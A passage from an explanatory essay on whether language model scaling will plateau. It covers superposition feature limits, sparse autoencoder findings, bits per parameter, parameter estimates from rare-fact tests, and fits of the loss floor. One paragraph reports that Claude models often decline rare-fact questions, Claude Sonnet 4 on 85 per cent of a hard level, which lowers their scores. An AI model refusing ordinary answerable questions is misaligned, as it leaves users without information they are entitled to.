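Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to this limit. Each AND has its own random group of neurons, and each of the AND's two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the group when it is on. The network then subtracts 1 and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the group stays on only if both inputs were on. Groups can share neurons, which causes some noise that the network averages and cuts off. Computing m′ ANDs this way takes on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons. For a million ANDs, ignoring constants, that is about 20,000 neurons, against a theoretical minimum of about 4,500. Representing a million features without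 computing anything from them would take about 20 neurons.

### A rough limit for a model of GPT-3's size

If each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters carries 2 usable bits, roughly what experiments on storing facts have found, the model has 350 billion usable bits. Solving m′ × log₂ m′ = 350 billion then gives an estimate of about 10 billion for m′, the number of features a model of this size could compute.

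The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. It would rise to about 80 billion if all 16 bits commonly used to store a parameter were usable. The formula based on neurons gives about 11 million features for one layer of GPT-3's width, and about a billion for all 96 layers. This is a tenth of the original estimate because the formula drops constants that the calculation from parameters keeps, such as the dozen or so n × n blocks of parameters in each layer.

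The theorem also may not apply to language models. It concerns features that are either on or off, while those in a language model vary in strength. The construction that nearly matches the limit assumes that at most two inputs are on at a time, and the network it requires grows exponentially with the number allowed. Adler and Shavit sketch a way to extend the limit to language models, by showing that a model trained on differently shuffled versions of a text would learn different functions, but they do not prove it.

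Shi and colleagues explain a more serious objection, which is that the theorem limits a design that must be able to produce any function in a large family. A trained model is a single function, which may have a short description. They cite a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes every possible pairwise AND of its inputs with fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's limit would seem to permit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because "all pairs" is a fixed list that the parameters don't need to specify. A language model may similarly have a general rule for handling numbers, which would cover millions of them with very few parameters.

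The figure of 10¹⁰ is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude limit on the concepts a model has to learn one by one because no rule generates them, such as most individual people, places and words. This limit rises almost in proportion to the number of parameters. On the same assumptions, a model with 3 trillion parameters, seventeen times as many as GPT-3, could compute about 160 billion features, roughly fifteen times as many.

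### What researchers have found in a real model

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find features in trained models. This second, smaller network learns a large dictionary of directions. It is trained to reconstruct the output of one of the model's layers as a sum of only a few of these directions, with a penalty for using many at once. If the method works, each direction corresponds to something recognisable.

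In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many features in the larger dictionaries were never active. In the largest, 65 per cent stayed off throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use. On average, fewer than 300 of these, or about 1 in 40,000, were active on any one token. The features were therefore very sparse, as superposition requires.

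Many of the features clearly represented concepts the model used. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set this feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in computer code, and forcing it on made the model report an error in code that had none.

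The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in the model. They said finding the rest with their method would take more computation than training the model did.

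They also found a rough rule for which concepts a dictionary includes. A concept was likely to have its own feature if it appeared at least about once in every N tokens, where N was the number of features in use. By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion features in use. The rule fitted all three dictionaries, but nobody has tested it with anywhere near a billion features.

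The count of 12 million features doesn't show how close Claude 3 Sonnet was to its limit, because it came from a single layer. If the full number is a thousand times larger, it would be slightly above the limit of 10 billion for a model of GPT-3's size. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so its own limit is unknown as well.

### Why nobody can yet count a model's features

A larger dictionary finds more features partly because it splits features that a smaller dictionary finds. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The eleven features may be concepts that the model distinguishes, or one concept that the method has split.

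Sparse autoencoders can split a single indivisible feature into several. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A random dictionary of 1,000 features scored better than the best possible dictionary of two on the measure that sparse autoencoders optimise. Researchers choose the dictionary's size in advance, so the number of features found partly reflects that choice.

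Leask and colleagues broke 49,152 features from GPT-2 into simpler components by training a second dictionary on them. The second dictionary had 2,304 components and reconstructed a little over half of the features' variance, using about four components per feature. These components might be closer to the model's real vocabulary, and the original features might be common combinations of them. A missing feature also does not prove that the model lacks the concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model with features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can refer to New York City without a feature for it.

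The results also depend on chance. A number called the seed determines the random starting values, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues report, 94 per cent of the features in one dictionary had a close match in another trained with a different seed. With some other training methods, the features differed substantially between seeds. Other work found that features that changed with the seed still tended to lie within the same small region of the space, so the dictionaries may have been describing the same information along different axes. If so, the information would be real but the number of features describing it would be partly arbitrary.

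Even a feature that looks meaningful is weak evidence that the model uses that unit. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of their dictionaries at random values, or kept them close to random, and trained only the rest. On a standard test of how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, these dictionaries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Some concepts also don't fit a single direction. Models appear to represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions, and it isn't obvious whether to count that as one feature, two or seven.

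These difficulties stem from the lack of an agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and preferred to call something a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it. Under that definition, listing the features in today's models would require knowing what much larger models would devote neurons to.

### From a limit to a date

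The second premise of the argument from uncountable concepts is therefore too strong. Nobody can count the concepts in a model, but its parameters limit how many it can learn one by one, and that limit can be estimated to within a factor of perhaps ten or a hundred. It is still hard to predict when gains will level off, because developers have a reason to build a larger model once the current one is full. Gains from adding capacity would end only when a model had room for every concept worth learning.

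The next table shows how much the result depends on the number of such concepts. It uses the same formula with 2 bits per parameter, and assumes that the largest models keep growing at the rate they did from GPT-3 in 2020 to models with an estimated 3 trillion parameters in 2026.

| Concepts worth learning | Parameters needed | When leading models would have room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15 billion | before GPT-3 |
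| 10 billion | 170 billion | 2020 |
| 100 billion | 1.8 trillion | about 2025 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | about 2030 |
| 10 trillion | 220 trillion | about 2035 |

Nobody has measured which row is right, and the number may not be fixed. It depends on the text. A concept that appears once per billion tokens would occur about 300 times in GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, but one that appears once per trillion would occur less than once on average. The number also depends on what people want from a model, since a rare chemistry concept may be useless to most users and extremely valuable to a few.

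Gains from added capacity might taper off gradually. If models learn common concepts first, each further billion concepts would be rarer and would improve the average prediction less, so the gains would shrink long before models learned the last useful concept. To predict when these gains will end, a forecaster would need to know how many concepts are worth learning and how much each improves prediction, and neither can be calculated from the parameter count.

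## How many facts fit in a parameter, and what happens when the space fills

The limit of about 10 billion features for a model of GPT-3's size assumes each parameter can hold 2 bits of information. The 2-bit figure comes from experiments in which researchers filled small models with made-up facts and worked out how much the models had stored.

### Two bits per parameter for biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. Because the values were random, a model could not work them out and had to store them. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits (2¹⁶ is about 65,500), and all of a person's details except the name took 47.6 bits. They turned these facts into short English biographies with varied wording and trained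 models on them from scratch. They then used each model's loss on the names and values alone to calculate the least information it must have stored.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether deep or shallow. At that rate, 10 million biographies, which contain roughly 500 million bits, fill a model of about 250 million parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

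After some further training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use the facts they had stored to answer questions about the other half. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 lost almost none of the stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

These conditions were ideal because the text contained little except the facts. In another experiment, seven eighths of the text described 100 million other people, too many for the model to learn. When each fact in the useful biographies appeared 100 times, the models stored up to 20 times less of that information than they did without the extra text. With a special marker in front of each useful biography, they stored half as much as they did without the extra text. A model trained on ordinary web pages probably stores well under 2 bits of useful facts per parameter.

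### Why random data gave 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with no facts or grammar. Each example was a string of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A trained model can be used to encode its training data in fewer bits, because likely tokens get short codes. The researchers counted this reduction as the amount memorised. As they added more strings, the amount rose and then stopped at a level proportional to the model's size, between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing parameters as 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

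Neither paper tested why the two figures differ, but the amount of training is one likely reason. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 strings each. A model with 20 million parameters is full at about 100,000 strings, so training would have repeated each string about 20,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography.

The other likely reason is that a model trained on random strings has nothing else to learn. A model trained on biographies also needs parameters for English sentences, and has to connect each fact to a name however the sentence is worded. So 3.6 is closer to raw storage capacity, and 2 is closer to the capacity for usable facts. Both figures come from models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

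### Does capacity grow exponentially with width?

A paper from October 2026 seems at first to contradict both figures. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained small transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. The facts were random triples of the same form as "Paris, capital of, France". For each set of facts, the researchers searched for the narrowest one-layer model that got every fact right. The required width d grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts N:

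d ≈ 2.76 × ln(N + 81) − 10.1.

So doubling the number of facts added only about 2 to the width. A width of about 19 was enough for the largest set, which had 49,920 facts, and at that width the layer had just 4,617 parameters.

Those 4,617 parameters cannot hold all the facts. Each fact has one of 16,640 possible answers, which takes 14 bits to store, so the whole set contains about 700,000 bits. That would be 152 bits per parameter, but a computer typically uses only 16 or 32 bits to store each parameter. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which holds d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Basareh and colleagues gave each person, place or thing its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts until it made up 99 per cent of all parameters. When they counted every parameter, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all sets of 1,560 facts or more.

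The paper therefore supports the figure of 2 bits. Ordinary language models have a fixed vocabulary, and Basareh and colleagues did not test whether the logarithmic growth would continue with a fixed table. When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, as they say earlier studies had done, the layer needed far more parameters, and the parameter count grew faster than the number of facts. Some earlier measurements may therefore have underestimated capacity.

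### How much of its training text a model could store

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 175 billion parameters can store 350 billion bits, or about 44 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits, it can store about 79 gigabytes.

To compare this with the training text, we need to know how much information each token carries. GPT-3's loss of about 1.73 is equivalent to 2.5 bits per token, which is the average amount of extra information needed to specify the next token to someone who already has GPT-3's general knowledge of language. The table compares GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens with the 15 trillion that Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024.

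| Training text | Information at 2.5 bits per token | Share that fits at 2 bits per parameter | Share that fits at 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens | 94 gigabytes | 47% | 84% |
| 15 trillion tokens | 4,700 gigabytes | 0.9% | 1.7% |

In theory, GPT-3 had room for at least about half of its training text. But it must have memorised far less, because developers usually show a model most of its text only once or a few times, and the experiments above needed hundreds of repetitions. When the training text is 15 trillion tokens long, the space is far too small to hold it.

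A model with 175 billion parameters that predicts 15 trillion tokens well must have generalised. Before training, a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens can only guess, so its loss is 15.6 bits per token. If training lowers the loss to 2.5 bits, the reduction is about 13 bits per token, or roughly 200 trillion bits over the whole text. The parameters can store only 2.8 trillion bits, even if all 16 bits of each are usable. Storing individual tokens could therefore account for at most 1.4 per cent of the reduction. The rest has to come from patterns that apply to many tokens, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic.

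This argument gets weaker as models grow. By the same calculation, a model with between 10 and 19 trillion parameters would have room for all 15 trillion tokens. Whether there will be much more text to train such models on is a separate question. Even if there isn't, they would have to be trained on the same text many times before they could memorise it.

### What happened when the models filled up

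Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real web text, where a model can memorise particular passages or learn patterns that help it predict all of them. To tell these apart, they compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text. If both models predicted a passage well, they attributed this to general knowledge of the language. They counted as memorisation only the amount by which the smaller model predicted the passage better than the reference model did.

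With a small set of passages, the models memorised nearly everything and predicted new text badly. Their predictions on new text got worse as the set approached their capacity, then improved quickly once the set exceeded it. Researchers call this fall, rise and second fall in error "double descent". By then, the amount memorised had stopped rising and begun to decline.

Morris and colleagues theorize that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns. The timing fits this theory. They also tested how often models could complete a passage from its opening. Models trained on the largest datasets completed new passages about as often as passages from their training data, so their apparent recall of the training text was mostly good prediction.

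A model can therefore keep improving after its storage is full, at least at predicting text. In these experiments, predictions of new text began to improve at about the point where storage ran out. Commercial models are long past that point. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, has room for less than a thousandth of its training text, yet Morris and colleagues describe it as state of the art.

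### Rare facts still need space

Generalisation doesn't help with a fact that follows from no pattern, such as the year in which a particular bridge opened.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured how many facts models can memorize, using real facts such as founding dates and legal representatives from a table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn with at least 95 per cent accuracy. Capacity rose linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger.

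They then trained models on Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts. They estimated that memorising all of it would require a model with about a trillion parameters, or 67 per fact, and 100 passes through the database. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had half a billion parameters.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues considered this almost implausible for ordinary training. Leading models have probably passed a trillion parameters since then, so repetition is now the harder requirement to meet. Models that saw the company facts fewer than about 35 times learned almost none of them reliably, and capacity kept rising until about 1,000 repetitions. Later facts also overwrote earlier ones, especially those that rarely appeared again.

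Some of this inefficiency may come from how the models were trained. Lu and colleagues found that models used as much space to learn who runs a company and which company that person runs as they did to learn two unrelated facts. Basareh and colleagues saw the same waste when they tuned only two training settings, but when they tuned more, models needed less width for facts that held in both directions. Better training might therefore make room for more related facts, but it cannot compress arbitrary ones.

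### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

In a paper first published in April 2026, Li (not Allen-Zhu's co-author) used rare facts to estimate the sizes of closed models, since storing such facts takes up space. The questions covered facts such as when an obscure museum was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li sorted them into seven levels of difficulty using six models of increasing strength. The weakest model that could answer a question determined its level, and questions that none could answer went into the hardest level.

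Li then tested 93 open models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score. Li's method uses this relationship in reverse to estimate a closed model's size from its score. The table gives some results from the revised version of the paper.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
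| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

The ranges are wide because a small difference in score means a large difference in size. An error of 8 points changes the size estimate about threefold. Only a couple of the open models had a trillion parameters or more, so the highest estimates are the least certain. The range for Grok 4 includes Musk's figure of 3 trillion, but it is wide enough to include almost any plausible figure.

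The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is probably low because the model often declines to answer, which earns no points even if it has stored the fact. On one of the harder levels, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85 per cent of the questions, compared with 15 per cent for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li treats the estimate as a lower bound for models that often decline.

The estimates also depend heavily on the scoring. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two main problems. About 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The code also rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This mostly helped small models, which would otherwise have lost points for wrong guesses. Their inflated scores made knowledge seem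 to rise slowly with size, so a high score implied an enormous model.

Fixing both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, a number that Sturb and LawrenceC did not trust either. Li replied that AI agents had helped produce the paper in about four days and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer subtracts points for wrong answers and gives 4.7 trillion. Depending on the scoring, estimates for the same model have been 1.5, 4.7 and 9.7 trillion.

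Li also found that, among open models of the same size, newer ones scored about the same on rare facts as older ones. This finding held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran, and it matters more for predicting a plateau. In the revised version, rare-fact scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. Scores at a fixed size on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have found ways to improve reasoning, but not knowledge of rare facts, without adding parameters.

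On Li's test, larger models still answer more questions correctly, with no sign of levelling off in the sizes measured. Even the best models answered only 22 to 28 per cent of the hardest questions correctly. But size is not enough if the training text seldom states a fact. Every text about a famous bridge gives its name, but only a few give the year it opened. Among the best-known places and institutions in the test, models got 73 per cent of the questions about names right, but only 47 per cent of those about founding or opening years.

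### Keeping facts outside the model

A model can also look facts up instead of memorising them. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) proved that a model which stores arbitrary facts internally needs parameters in proportion to the number of facts, using the same kind of counting argument that limits computed features. If the model can query a database, the parameters it needs depend on how many kinds of question there are, such as birthplace or occupation, and not on how many people the database covers, because it only has to recognise the kind of question, copy the name into a query and copy out the answer.

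They then trained very small models on invented biographies. Models that had to memorise needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact. Models with a database stopped needing more parameters at around 1,000 facts. Below that number, they memorised the answers even though they could have looked them up, and they failed when the researchers gave them a new database. With more facts, they learned to write queries that worked on any database. As in the experiments with web text, the models learned the general method once there was too much to memorise.

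Looking up a fact is slower than recalling it, and a model has to detect that a fact might be relevant before it can search for it. A chemist who remembers an obscure reaction may see a use for it that would never have prompted a search. It is hard to say how useful this kind of knowledge is, and the experiments on storage do not measure it. If it is of little use, developers could keep rare facts in databases and would have less reason to pay for larger models, even though larger models would still store more facts.

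## Where scaling laws put the loss floor

Forecasters can't date the end of scaling from the capacity of models, so they have also tried to date it from loss curves. A curve that shows where the loss floor lies also shows how much loss developers can still remove. Researchers have estimated the floor several times since 2020, and their estimates differ enough to change the forecast.

### Two laws that could not both hold

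Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that two of their own scaling laws contradicted each other beyond a certain size of model. One law gave the loss when compute was the limit, and the other gave it when data was the limit:

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Here C is in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The loss is in nats per token, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

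The contradiction came from the advice in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" on how to use extra compute. Its measurements implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about five times larger but train it on less than twice as many tokens. According to the compute law, the loss would then fall by 11 per cent. According to the data law, that increase in tokens could lower the loss by only 5 or 6 per cent. If both trends continue, the compute law must eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allows.

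Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their scaling laws would break down by around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. That is about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, less than three times the amount used to train GPT-3 in 2020. They warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

The warning was justified, because the two lines meet at a narrow angle, so a small change in either one moves the crossing point a long way. The paper contains two rounded formulas for how many tokens efficient training uses, and they differ by less than a factor of two. The laws cross at about 11,000 petaflop-days and a loss of 1.67 with one formula, and at about 110,000 petaflop-days and a loss of 1.49 with the other.

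Kaplan and colleagues cautiously interpreted the crossing to mean that at least one law would fail at or before that point. They also conjectured, more boldly, that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in the text, in which case 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the loss floor.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that Kaplan and colleagues' advice on spending compute was wrong. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, as training proceeds, and a model reaches its best loss only once the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so losses measured early in a run, while the rate was still high, made training on few tokens look worse than it was. Most of their models were also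 very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run and trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests than DeepMind's Gopher, which used the same compute. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth of the tokens.

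This change removes most of the contradiction. If tokens grow with the square root of compute, the loss can fall as C^(−0.0475) under the data law, close to the compute law's C^(−0.050). The two lines are then nearly parallel, so the point where they cross no longer means much. The predicted breakdown therefore came largely from adding too little data. Gopher's training had already used about two thirds of the compute at the original crossing, but developers then changed how they trained models, so the prediction was never cleanly tested.

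### A formula with a floor in it

The 2020 laws had no floor, but Hoffmann and colleagues included one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. Together, these two terms are the excess loss.

The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the parameter term by 21 per cent, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 18 per cent. Neither doubling affects the other term or the floor, E.

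For a model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, like GPT-3, the formula predicts a loss of 2.00, made up of 1.69 from the floor, 0.06 from the parameter term and 0.25 from the data term. (GPT-3's actual loss of about 1.73 was measured on different text, so the two numbers are not comparable.) By this formula, GPT-3 was limited far more by its amount of training data than by its size, since even an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would lower the loss by only 0.06.

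E is an estimate, chosen to make the formula best fit the experiments, and the losses in those experiments were all well above it. The experiments that compared models at equal compute went up to 3 × 10²¹ operations, about a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

### Two fits of the same experiments

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the data, so they recovered it from a figure in the original paper, where each dot was a trained model and its colour showed its loss. They converted the colours back into numbers, which gave them 240 usable results, with each loss accurate to about 0.01. Fitting the same formula to these results gave a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69.

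They found two causes for the difference. The published paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed this and explained that they had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the remaining errors look too small to be worth reducing.

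The table compares the constants and the losses that the formula predicts from them for two models. The unrounded 2022 constants come from comments in the source file of the original paper.

| | 2022 fit, as printed | 2022 fit, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
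| Loss with 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 2.002 | 1.976 | 2.009 |
| Loss with 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.801 | 1.795 | 1.878 |
| Excess loss of the larger model | 0.111 | 0.101 | 0.061 |

For the model of GPT-3's size, the printed constants and the refit agree to within 0.01, though part of this agreement is luck, because the gap is 0.03 with the unrounded constants. For the larger model, they differ nearly twofold on how much loss is left to remove. Further scaling could raise the typical probability of the right token by at most 12 per cent if this excess is 0.111, or 6 per cent if it is 0.061.

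The two fits can predict similar losses for the same model despite having different floors. The refit's floor is higher, but its data term shrinks faster as tokens are added. Over the range of the experiments these differences nearly cancel, and they only become obvious with much more data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would distinguish the fits, since the original predicts a loss of about 1.80 and the refit about 1.88. But training it would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 40,000 times the most compute used for any run in the equal-compute experiments, and someone would have to measure its loss on Hoffmann's text.

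The refit is better than the formula Hoffmann and colleagues published. For a model of Chinchilla's size, it implies an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio they used and the results of their other two methods. The published formula implies about 70. Even so, the standard error on the refitted floor is 0.03, about half of the 0.061 by which the larger model's loss is estimated to exceed that floor.

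A better search for the constants doesn't remove all the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four sets of real training runs, including the one recovered from Hoffmann's figure. For each set, they ran the standard fitting procedure and then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss.

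Some of that spread came from poor searching, since the standard procedure produced fits whose error was 2 to 180 per cent higher than that of the best possible fit. But in an artificial example, two fits with errors within 1 per cent of the best still differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted. This can happen because curves with many different combinations of floor and steepness pass almost equally close to the same points.

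A formula can also fit its data well and still forecast badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this on Hoffmann's runs. The formula described the runs well when all of them were included in the fit, but when the researchers fitted it to the smaller runs and used it to predict the larger ones, the errors grew with the gap in compute.

The shape of the formula is an assumption, and fitting a different formula to the same runs could give a different floor. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) uses theory to derive a law in which only the larger of the two excess terms counts, so whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, determines the loss. Under this law, Hoffmann's sum is a special case for training that balances the two.

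### The newest estimate

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026), Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo estimated a loss floor for recent web text. They measured loss per byte (roughly per character in English) so they could compare models with different tokenizers. They used 96 passages from pages that a web archive collected in August 2026. They chose recent pages to reduce the chance that the models had seen the text in training, though some passages could still have quoted older text.

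The method relies on groups of similar models. Averaging several models' predictions usually gives a lower loss than the models have individually, because some of their errors cancel. Researchers can measure this improvement without knowing the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore divided the loss into the floor, the part that averaging removes, and the part due to errors that all the models in a group share. They assumed that the last two parts each shrink as a power law as models grow.

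The fit used 28 groups from five families of models, with between 70 million and 15 billion parameters. Each family had its own power laws, but all five shared one loss floor, which was 0.317 nats per byte in the best fit.

To see how firmly the data supported this number, they fixed the floor at other values and refitted the power laws for the shared errors each time. They kept every floor for which the squared error was no more than about 26 per cent above its minimum. These floors ranged from 0.260 to 0.352.

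The top of that range was already impossible, because two models had gone below it. Kimi-K2-Base had a loss of 0.340 on the same passages, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, an openly available Chinese model, had 0.334. The floor can't be higher than a loss that a model has reached, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cut the range off at DeepSeek's result, leaving 0.260 to 0.334.

The share of DeepSeek's loss that better models could still remove is its distance from the floor divided by the loss itself. If the floor is at the bottom of the range, this is (0.3337 − 0.2602) / 0.3337, or 22 per cent. At the best estimate it is 5 per cent. At the top it is zero, but only because the top of the range is set at DeepSeek's own loss, so this is not evidence that DeepSeek has reached the floor. Without DeepSeek, Kimi-K2-Base would have set the upper limit and would have appeared to have nothing left to gain. The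 next open model to do better will lower the limit again, and a closed model may already have a lower loss that has not been measured.

The lower end is also less secure than it looks. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the result a sensitivity range, not a full confidence interval. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of passages, random differences between training runs and the fitted laws for disagreement. They also compared their formula with one that uses a single power law for all of the excess loss. The two predicted the loss of the available models about equally well, and only larger model families could show which is right.

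The estimate is still a useful check on the older ones. In Kaplan's data a token averaged 4.3 characters, so a floor of 1.7 nats per token would be about 0.40 nats per byte. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is about 16 per cent below that. The texts are different, so the comparison doesn't disprove the 2020 conjecture, but it gives no reason to think 1.7 was a limit on language in general.

### The floor belongs to the text

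Every collection of text has its own loss floor, so there is no single "entropy of language" for English. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated their estimate on C4, a collection of web text from 2019, and got different results, which the table shows in nats per byte.

| | C4 (2019) | Recent web text (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Qwen2.5-72B | 0.479 | 0.395 |
| Loss of DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.430 | 0.366 |
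| Loss of GLM-4.5-Base | 0.417 | 0.353 |
| Best estimate of the floor | 0.385 | 0.317 |
| Range for the floor | 0.320 to 0.417 | 0.260 to 0.334 |

The same three models predicted C4 less accurately, and the best estimate of its floor is 21 per cent higher. The ranges for the two floors overlap slightly, so it is less certain that the floors differ than that the losses do. An earlier estimate for C4 is compatible with this but can't be compared directly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted Hoffmann's formula to C4 and obtained a floor of about 1.87 nats per token, while the refit for Hoffmann's own text gave 1.82. That difference is weak evidence that the floors differ, because the refit alone has a standard error of 0.03.

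A longer context can lower the floor. Suppose a story reports that a coin landed heads and mentions the result again ten pages later. If a model's context holds only the last page, it can do no better than give heads and tails equal probability, so its lowest possible loss on the second mention is 0.69. With the whole story in context, the loss can fall to zero. Extra context never raises the loss of an ideal predictor, and it often lowers it.

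Majumdar divides the remaining uncertainty by whether more information could remove it. A question about a company's private software may be impossible for a model to answer without the code but easy with it. Someone's choice between two equally good story endings may remain unpredictable whatever information the model has. Giving a model search tools or documents therefore changes its loss floor as well as its performance.

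When researchers report loss per token, the floor depends on the tokenizer as well as the text. If a text has a floor of 0.317 nats per byte, a tokenizer that averages four bytes per token gives a floor of 1.27 nats per token. One that averages five bytes gives 1.59, although the text is no harder to predict.

A thought experiment from Kaplan and colleagues shows why the floor is not a limit on intelligence. They imagined adding a string of random tokens to every passage. Suppose a passage of 1,000 tokens has a floor of 1.8 and a model's loss on it is 2.0. Adding 100 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 raises the average floor to 2.62 and the model's loss to 2.80, because even an ideal predictor has a loss of 10.8 on each random token. The model is exactly as capable as before, but its loss looks much worse and most of that loss is impossible to remove.

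Names, dates and choices of wording in real text are partly arbitrary, so they contribute to the loss floor even though predicting them doesn't test reasoning. Majumdar gives computer code as an example. Many programs can meet the same specification with different variable names and layouts, so nobody could predict the exact text of the next one. A model that wrote a correct program every time would still have a loss above zero on code, even with nothing left to learn about solving the task.

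### What a known floor would be worth

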